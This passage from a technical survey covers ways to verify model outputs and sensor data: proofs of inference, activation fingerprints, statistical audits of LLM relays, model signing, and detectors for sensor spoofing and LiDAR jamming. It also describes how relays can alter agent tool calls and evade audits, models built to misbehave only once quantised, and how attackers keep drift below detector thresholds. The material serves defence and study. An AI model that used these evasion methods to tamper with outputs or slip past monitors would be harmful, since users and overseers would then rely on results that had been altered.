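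*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes opening only a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM. A small, targeted change could fall outside the sampled paths.

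### Fingerprints of the model's activations

A lighter check compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The provider sends a compact summary of these activations with the response. Someone with the same model then runs it on the same text and checks the activations against the summary, allowing for small rounding differences.

TOPLOC, one such method, records the largest activations in the final hidden layer. Another, from *DiFR* (2025), multiplies the list of activations a by a random table of numbers P and sends

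f = Pa,

which is much shorter than a. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that this needs as few as two tokens to match the accuracy of earlier methods, and sends 25% to 75% less data.

These checks are suited to catching providers that might secretly use a compressed model to save money. To produce a valid fingerprint, such a provider would have to run the full model as well, which would cancel the saving. Somebody who wants to change an answer may be willing to pay for that extra run. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that a dishonest provider can write any text, run the model over it afterwards and send fingerprints that match. A relay could do the same with an altered tool call if the model's weights are public. If the weights are secret, the relay can't produce a matching fingerprint, but an ordinary user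 can't check one either.

A variant called Token-DiFR compares the tokens themselves with those that a trusted copy of the model generates using the same random seed. This should expose an altered command, because the copy would have produced a different one. The checker still has to run the model again, so an agent that needs the result of the check before acting would have to wait.

### Statistical audits

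Users who have neither the weights nor the provider's help can compare answers. In Model Equality Testing, a method from 2025, the auditor collects many responses from a trusted copy of the model and many from the service, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The measure of difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

D² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 · average k(a, b),

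where k scores how similar two texts are, a and a′ are trusted responses, and b and b′ come from the service. If both come from the same model, the texts are about as similar between the sets as within them, and D² is close to zero.

A relay can make the difference harder to detect by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a fraction ε of them, D shrinks to εD, and the auditor needs roughly 1/ε² times as many responses. If 200 responses are enough to detect a complete substitution, detecting a 10% substitution would take about 20,000. IRIS, a newer method that Wu and colleagues describe, compares responses with profiles of known models and is designed to work for partial substitution too, but it can recognise only models that have a profile. Other researchers have trained weak models to imitate the fingerprints of stronger ones.

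Results can also change over time. When Wu and colleagues retested relays 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had switched between suspicious and normal. An audit therefore describes a service only at the time of testing.

Audits are poorly suited to finding a single altered field. An attacker who changes one package name in one response leaves the other responses intact, so the overall distribution of outputs hardly shifts. The auditor's test questions may also never trigger the tampering, as with the relay that activated only for unsupervised agents on Rust or Go projects.

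Luo and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged 54.2% of runs in which a relay altered a command and had the model rewrite the surrounding text. At the setting they used, the test should flag only about 5% of honest runs. This result is less clear-cut than they suggest when they argue that such tampered responses are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. An audit may therefore reveal that a relay tampers often, but it can't identify the altered command, and it usually finishes after the agent has run that command.

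### Signing models and firmware

Signatures on model files and firmware detect changes made in storage or during download, such as edits to a model in an open registry, if they cover the chat template and the computation graph as well as the weights. Checking them takes little computation, since the machine hashes the file only once per load.

However, a signature applies only to one exact file. Many users run a quantised copy of a model, with the weights rounded to save memory. The copy has a different hash, so the original signature doesn't apply to it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The gap matters because researchers have built models that misbehave only after they are quantised. Whoever makes the quantised copy can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person as well.

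Malicious code added before the signing step, as the LiDAR trojan could be, gets a valid signature. Attackers can also sign malicious code themselves if they steal the signing key. If LiteLLM's developers had kept a signing key in the release process that exposed their publishing token, the attackers could probably have signed their versions.

Reproducible builds close part of this gap. The developer sets up the build so that the same source code always produces exactly the same file, which lets others build it themselves and compare hashes. Such a comparison would have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, which didn't match the public source code. AEGIS combines this with a public log of every release, so the operator can't secretly give one user a different version. Neither measure helps when the malicious code is in the source itself and reviewers miss it. Rebuilding model weights would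 mean repeating the training, which almost nobody can afford.

### Adoption by late 2026

Luo and colleagues found in May 2026 that model providers attached no verifiable integrity tags to their responses. Little seems to have changed since. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) acknowledges that users can't currently check that a response came from the model a developer names. It mentions a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model and an attacker who alters the text. FlashProve is a prototype, and the published measurements are for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not Claude.

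TEEs have reached the market sooner. OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala offer relays or model services that run in TEEs, and Meta uses TEEs for its private AI features in WhatsApp. OpenGradient's relay also signs a hash of each response, but the user can check it only after sending the prompt. The relay has 10,434 lines of code, compared with 1,236 for AEGIS by the same count, so it is harder to review.

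A developer therefore can't yet verify a Claude or GPT tool call that arrives through an ordinary relay. Besides connecting directly to the provider, the main alternative is to use a relay that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which still carries some hardware risk.

### A genuine answer can still be wrong

All these methods establish where an output or file came from, or at least make its claimed origin more plausible, but none shows that the output is correct. A model that writes insecure code by mistake still gets a valid signature, and a proof of inference confirms only that the model produced that code.

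These methods also don't show that the input was genuine. If an attacker has raised the refund limit in a shop's database, as in the earlier example, the provider's signature on the model's approval is still valid, because the hash of the request covers the false limit along with the rest of the text. A sealed relay would pass everything on unchanged, and a proof would show that the right weights produced the approval. To catch the false limit, the shop would have to check the database entry or compare the refund with some independent rule.

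## Detecting interference at run time and limiting the damage

A valid signature on sensor data doesn't show that the sensor measured the world correctly, because nobody can sign the light that enters a camera or the echo that returns to a LiDAR. While moving, a vehicle can check whether each reading is consistent with earlier readings and with its other sensors. These checks miss some attacks and raise some false alarms, so engineers also limit what the system may do when its data are wrong.

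### Comparing each reading with a prediction

A tracker that uses a Kalman filter predicts each object's position before the next measurement arrives. Engineers call the gap between the measurement z and the prediction p the innovation. If nobody is tampering, its variance is P + R, the prediction's variance plus the measurement's. The chi-squared test computes

q = (z − p)² / (P + R)

and raises an alarm if q is above a threshold. For a single measured value, a threshold of 3.84 gives a false alarm on 5% of normal readings.

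In the earlier drift example, malware places every measurement 0.8 m to one side of the prediction, and both variances are 1 m². Each reading gives q = 0.64 / 2 = 0.32, far below the threshold of 3.84, while the estimate moves 0.4 m per frame. ArduPilot, open-source flight software for drones, uses a similar test. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, it rejects a reading when the test ratio is above 1, and good sensors usually stay below 0.3 in flight.

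A test that adds up the gaps over many frames can do better, because ordinary errors mostly cancel out while the malware's errors are all in the same direction. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation, √2, gives 0.57, which adds up to 7.9 over 14 frames. Without the malware, the sum would have a standard deviation of √14 ≈ 3.7, so the total is about 2.1 standard deviations from zero, just past the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. By then the estimate is already 5.6 m off.

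Engineers can make false alarms rarer by requiring stronger evidence, but that takes longer to build up. The table shows this trade-off for the signed sum, applied to the same attack at 15 frames a second. Its figures are for software that tests consecutive blocks of frames and an attack that starts at the beginning of a block.

| False alarms per test | Frames needed | Delay | Drift when the alarm sounds | Average time between false alarms, per object |
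|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 0.9 s | 5.2 m | 17 seconds |
| 1% | 21 | 1.4 s | 8.4 m | 2.3 minutes |
| 0.1% | 34 | 2.3 s | 13.6 m | 38 minutes |

A car that tracks 20 objects would get a false alarm about every two minutes even on the strictest setting. The attacker can also evade the test by having the malware shift each measurement by 0.4 m instead of 0.8 m, because the 13-frame sum then reaches only about one standard deviation. A 49-frame test would catch this slower attack, but only after 3.3 seconds and 9.8 m of drift.

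Many published tests add up q instead of the signed gaps, which discards the direction of the error. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, compared two of these with the single-reading test. A windowed test adds the last few values of q. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

S = max(0, S + q − b)

and raises an alarm when S passes a limit. The constant b, which must be at least about 1 for a single sensor, stops the total from growing in normal operation.

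Tunga and colleagues measured each test by how far an attacker could push the system without raising an alarm. With one sensor and the 5% thresholds, an attacker can hold every gap at 1.96 standard deviations under the single-reading test, at 1.30 under a 14-frame window, and at about 1 under CUSUM. Using past readings therefore roughly halves the gap an attacker can maintain. The malware in the example needs a gap of only 0.57, so it passes all three tests. Its squared gaps total 14 × 0.32 = 4.48 over the window, against a limit of 23.7. That total is suspiciously low, since ordinary noise would produce one so small less than 1% of the time, but the attacker could hide this by adding noise.

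CUSUM has another advantage over the chi-squared test, which keeps no running total. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker must know CUSUM's running total to stay exactly at its limit. An attacker who settles for a smaller push doesn't need to know it.

An attack that sets off an alarm may still succeed if people ignore brief alarms. In a simulation in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026), the test statistic rose above its limit when the attack began, then quickly fell below it and stayed there. An operator could easily mistake such a brief alarm for a passing fault.

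The most worrying recent result concerns a whole set of monitors. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026), ud din and Ahmed simulated a lane-keeping system at 20 km/h. Their attacker had no design data, only recordings of normal traffic on the vehicle's internal network, and altered only the vehicle's reported position in the lane. The vehicle moved up to 1.25 m off course, where 0.9 m was enough to take it out of its lane, and stayed outside the lane for 9.2 seconds.

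Seven monitors, each set to a false alarm rate of 1%, raised alarms at most 2.4% of the time during this attack, compared with 66% to 100% during cruder attacks. Five of the seven were neural networks or similar learned detectors. The others were a chi-squared test and a check that data kept arriving. None was a signed-sum test, so the result doesn't show that such a test would fail. The attack also depended on a network that doesn't authenticate messages and a vehicle with no second sensor for lane position.

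### When sensors check one another

A second source of data can expose a false reading that looks plausible on its own. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) explains that false satellite signals don't affect inertial sensors, so the two sets of readings diverge when somebody spoofs the receiver. ArduPilot compares each new satellite position with one predicted from the inertial sensors. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* shows the log of a real flight in which interference, probably from a powerful radio tower, gave the drone false positions and speeds. The drone switched to landing soon after the innovations, which measure the gap between satellite readings and predictions, passed the limit of 0.8 for both position and speed.

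Cross-checks fail when one attack affects everything they compare. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, simulated a group of drones that check their satellite positions against the measured distances between them. If a spoofer slowly shifts all the positions by the same amount, the distances still match. One such check flagged 1 of 60 attacks (1.7%), less than its 5% false alarm rate.

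The drones' built-in checks did no better. In 20 runs with eight simulated drones, the standard flight software raised no alarms while the group drifted about 10 m. A separate monitor that analysed the whole sequence of innovations caught all 20 attacks at each speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm per second. It raised a false alarm in 1 of 10 normal flights, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

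An alarm shows that the drones' estimated positions are wrong but does not correct them. Park and Yoo therefore gave four of the eight drones an independent position reference, such as a camera that recognises known landmarks. By combining these references with the distances, they located the other four drones with a median error of 0.39 m. The method needs at least three trustworthy references that are not in a straight line. In a separate test, the error was 0.31 m when an attacker controlled a quarter of the references and 2.27 m when the attacker controlled half.

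Cross-checking sensors also helps little if the software follows one sensor anyway, as it apparently did in the vehicle with the LiDAR trojan. Hallyburton and Pajic add that a disagreement may not reveal which sensor is wrong unless there are enough sensors or one independent reference. With three independent sensors, the software can reject a reading that the other two contradict, but an attacker who compromises two sensors can control the result.

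Combining data from different sensors can also spread an error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack on the software that corrects LiDAR data for the vehicle's movement during a scan. The software uses satellite positions, so false positions distort the LiDAR data even when the LiDAR works properly. Comparing the LiDAR data with the satellite positions is then no longer an independent check. The researchers doubt that the attack is practical, because the attacker would need to see the victim's LiDAR data.

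One way to contain such errors is to run several estimates in parallel. PX4, another open-source flight program, can run several Kalman filters on different combinations of sensors and use the one whose data are most consistent. According to its documentation, a single filter protects against lost data but not against sufficiently inaccurate data. Consistent data can still be false, since a careful attacker supplies values that change smoothly.

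### Using a camera's covered pixels

A camera may already contain a suitable reference for detecting radio interference. In many image sensors, the manufacturer puts some pixels under an opaque cover to measure the sensor's dark level. These pixels should stay dark wherever the camera is pointed, but interference in the circuits changes them along with the rest of the image.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) turned this into a detector in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. It computes the standard deviation of the covered pixels within a frame and raises an alarm above a set level. The standard deviation averaged 1.5 in normal frames and 40.4 under attack. They tested four sensors at frequencies from 25 to 100 MHz and varied the power, distance, angle, cable length and temperature.

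The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the missed attack rate. The area under the curve is the chance that an attacked frame scores higher than a normal one.

| Image sensor | Area under the curve | Equal error rate | False alarms a minute at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 0.996 | 2.7% | 49 |
| IMX219 | 0.980 | 4.2% | 76 |
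| IMX708 | 0.992 | 0.9% | 16 |
| IMX378 | 0.991 | 1.2% | 22 |

The check took 0.000135 seconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, whereas a neural network needed 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A camera could therefore run the check on every frame. Because of the false alarms shown in the last column, the camera should not act on one frame alone. Requiring an alarm in most of several consecutive frames would remove many of them.

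Zhang, Yang and colleagues raise the detector's 2.7% miss rate to the 30th power and conclude that an attacker has practically no chance of getting 30 frames in a row past it. This assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. An attack too weak to trigger an alarm in one frame will probably be too weak in the next as well, so the real chance could be far higher.

The experiments took place in a laboratory, with the antenna 5 to 20 cm from the sensor. Most manufacturers don't give users access to the covered pixels, so the researchers taped over ordinary ones instead. Carmakers would need the manufacturers' help to use the real ones. The detector would also miss an attack with a laser or a bright light, because the light never reaches the covered pixels.

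### Rebuilding a jammed LiDAR image

Detecting that a vehicle's LiDAR is being jammed does not give the vehicle usable data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* introduced PULSAR-Net in April 2026 to try to recover that data. A LiDAR records how the returning light changes over time, then normally keeps only the strongest peak. Under jamming, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the weaker real echo is still in the recording.

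PULSAR-Net separates real echoes from an attacker's false pulses by comparing the recordings from laser beams that the LiDAR fires at the same moment. The attacker's light spreads over the whole sensor, so every receiver records the same pattern of false pulses, while real echoes from different objects arrive at different times. A neural network labels each part of the recording as background, real echo or attack. The software then removes the attack pulses and calculates the distance from the strongest remaining peak.

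The researchers trained PULSAR-Net only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a LiDAR they had developed with a major manufacturer. Jamming hid nearly every vehicle from the detectors. Paired with the best detector, PULSAR-Net recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. The driving tests included no recordings without jamming, so the detector might have missed some of the remaining 27% anyway.

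The method processed about 32 frames a second on an RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card, which is fast enough for a car with that much computing power to spare. It also depends on several beams being used at once. On simulated data, one detector scored 63 out of 100 with five beams at a time and only 0.9 with one.

The reconstruction may contain objects that aren't there. A false car could make a vehicle brake just as a spoofed one would. The detection scores count such errors, but the researchers didn't separately analyse their effect on driving. They recommend starting PULSAR-Net only after another program has detected jamming, and say the vehicle must still slow down or reach a safe place. Because the reconstruction misses more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles, the recovered data are better suited to reaching a safe place than to continuing the trip.

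### Keeping a position during jamming

Satellite receivers can reduce interference before it reaches their software. An anti-jam antenna combines several small antennas so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out. If it weakened the jamming signal by 30 dB, the jammer in the earlier example would need 1,000 W instead of 1 W to have the same effect from 10 km, or would have to come within about 320 m. The antenna helps less when there are more jammers than it can cancel, or when a jammer lies in the same direction as the satellites.

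Inertial sensors can cover short interruptions. With the acceleration error used earlier, 0.01 m/s², the position error reaches 1 m after about 14 seconds. That may be enough time for a car to pull over. A drone over open country can tolerate a larger error, so it can fly on inertial sensors for longer.

### Restricting what a wrong answer can do

Some protections don't require anyone to recognise an attack. An independent safety controller is a small program, separate from the main one, that blocks commands it considers dangerous. In a car, it might measure the distance d to the nearest obstacle and allow a speed v only if

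v · t + v² / (2a) ≤ d,

where t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. With d = 30 m, t = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s², the limit is about 62 km/h. The controller would refuse to let the car go faster, whatever the planner asked for.

The rule depends on measuring d accurately. In the cruise-control experiment by Zhou and colleagues, emergency braking helped only when it had its own camera. If a controller also shares a computer with the main program, the same malware may compromise both. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that monitors at this level work best against large or lasting errors and may miss subtle ones.

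Software agents can have fixed limits too. In the shop whose refund limit an attacker raised to $5,000, the payment program could refuse any automatic refund above $200. It would also need a daily limit on total automatic refunds, because 1,000 false refunds of $50 would cost $50,000. The shop should store both limits where neither the agent nor its database can change them.

A system can wait for a person's approval before taking larger actions. This helps if the person has enough time and a separate source of information. In the cruise-control test, the warning came too late for most drivers to react. A developer who reads a tool call before it runs sees the altered command itself, but a radiologist who confirms an AI diagnosis from an altered scan is looking at the same false image the AI used.

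### When a safe stop is what the attacker wants

A system usually stops when none of its data are reliable, but this gives an attacker a way to halt it. The emergency stop that the LiDAR trojan caused looked like an ordinary sensor fault. A stop may be enough for someone who wants to block a road, delay a delivery or capture a drone, and a more sensitive detector lets them cause one with less interference.

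A gradual response makes this less rewarding. A car that slows from 60 to 30 km/h at the first sign of trouble cuts its braking distance from about 20 m to 5 m and can speed up again after a false alarm. It should stop completely only if the problem continues or an obstacle may be close. The right fallback also depends on what happens if the system does nothing:

| System | Risk of stopping at once | Safer fallback |
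|---|---|---|
| Car | Traffic behind may hit it | Slow down, then stop away from moving traffic |
| Drone | It may come down on people, in water or near the attacker | Stay level, leave the affected area if possible, then land at a site chosen in advance |
| Diagnostic tool | An urgent patient waits longer | Withhold the result and have a doctor decide from other evidence |

A car can stay where it stops, but it needs some working sensors to get off the road. A drone has to land before its battery runs out. Landing immediately, as ArduPilot did near the radio tower, is sensible over an empty field but dangerous over a motorway. The drone may be unable to return home if it navigates by the signal that the attacker is jamming.

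A diagnostic tool can usually withhold an answer safely when the scan is routine. For a suspected stroke, where minutes matter, the hospital needs a doctor who can take over immediately. That doctor should not rely on the suspect file alone. Comparing the file with a copy taken directly from the scanner, an earlier scan or a new scan could reveal a change made in the archive. If the malware is on the scanner's own workstation, however, a direct copy or a new scan would not help.
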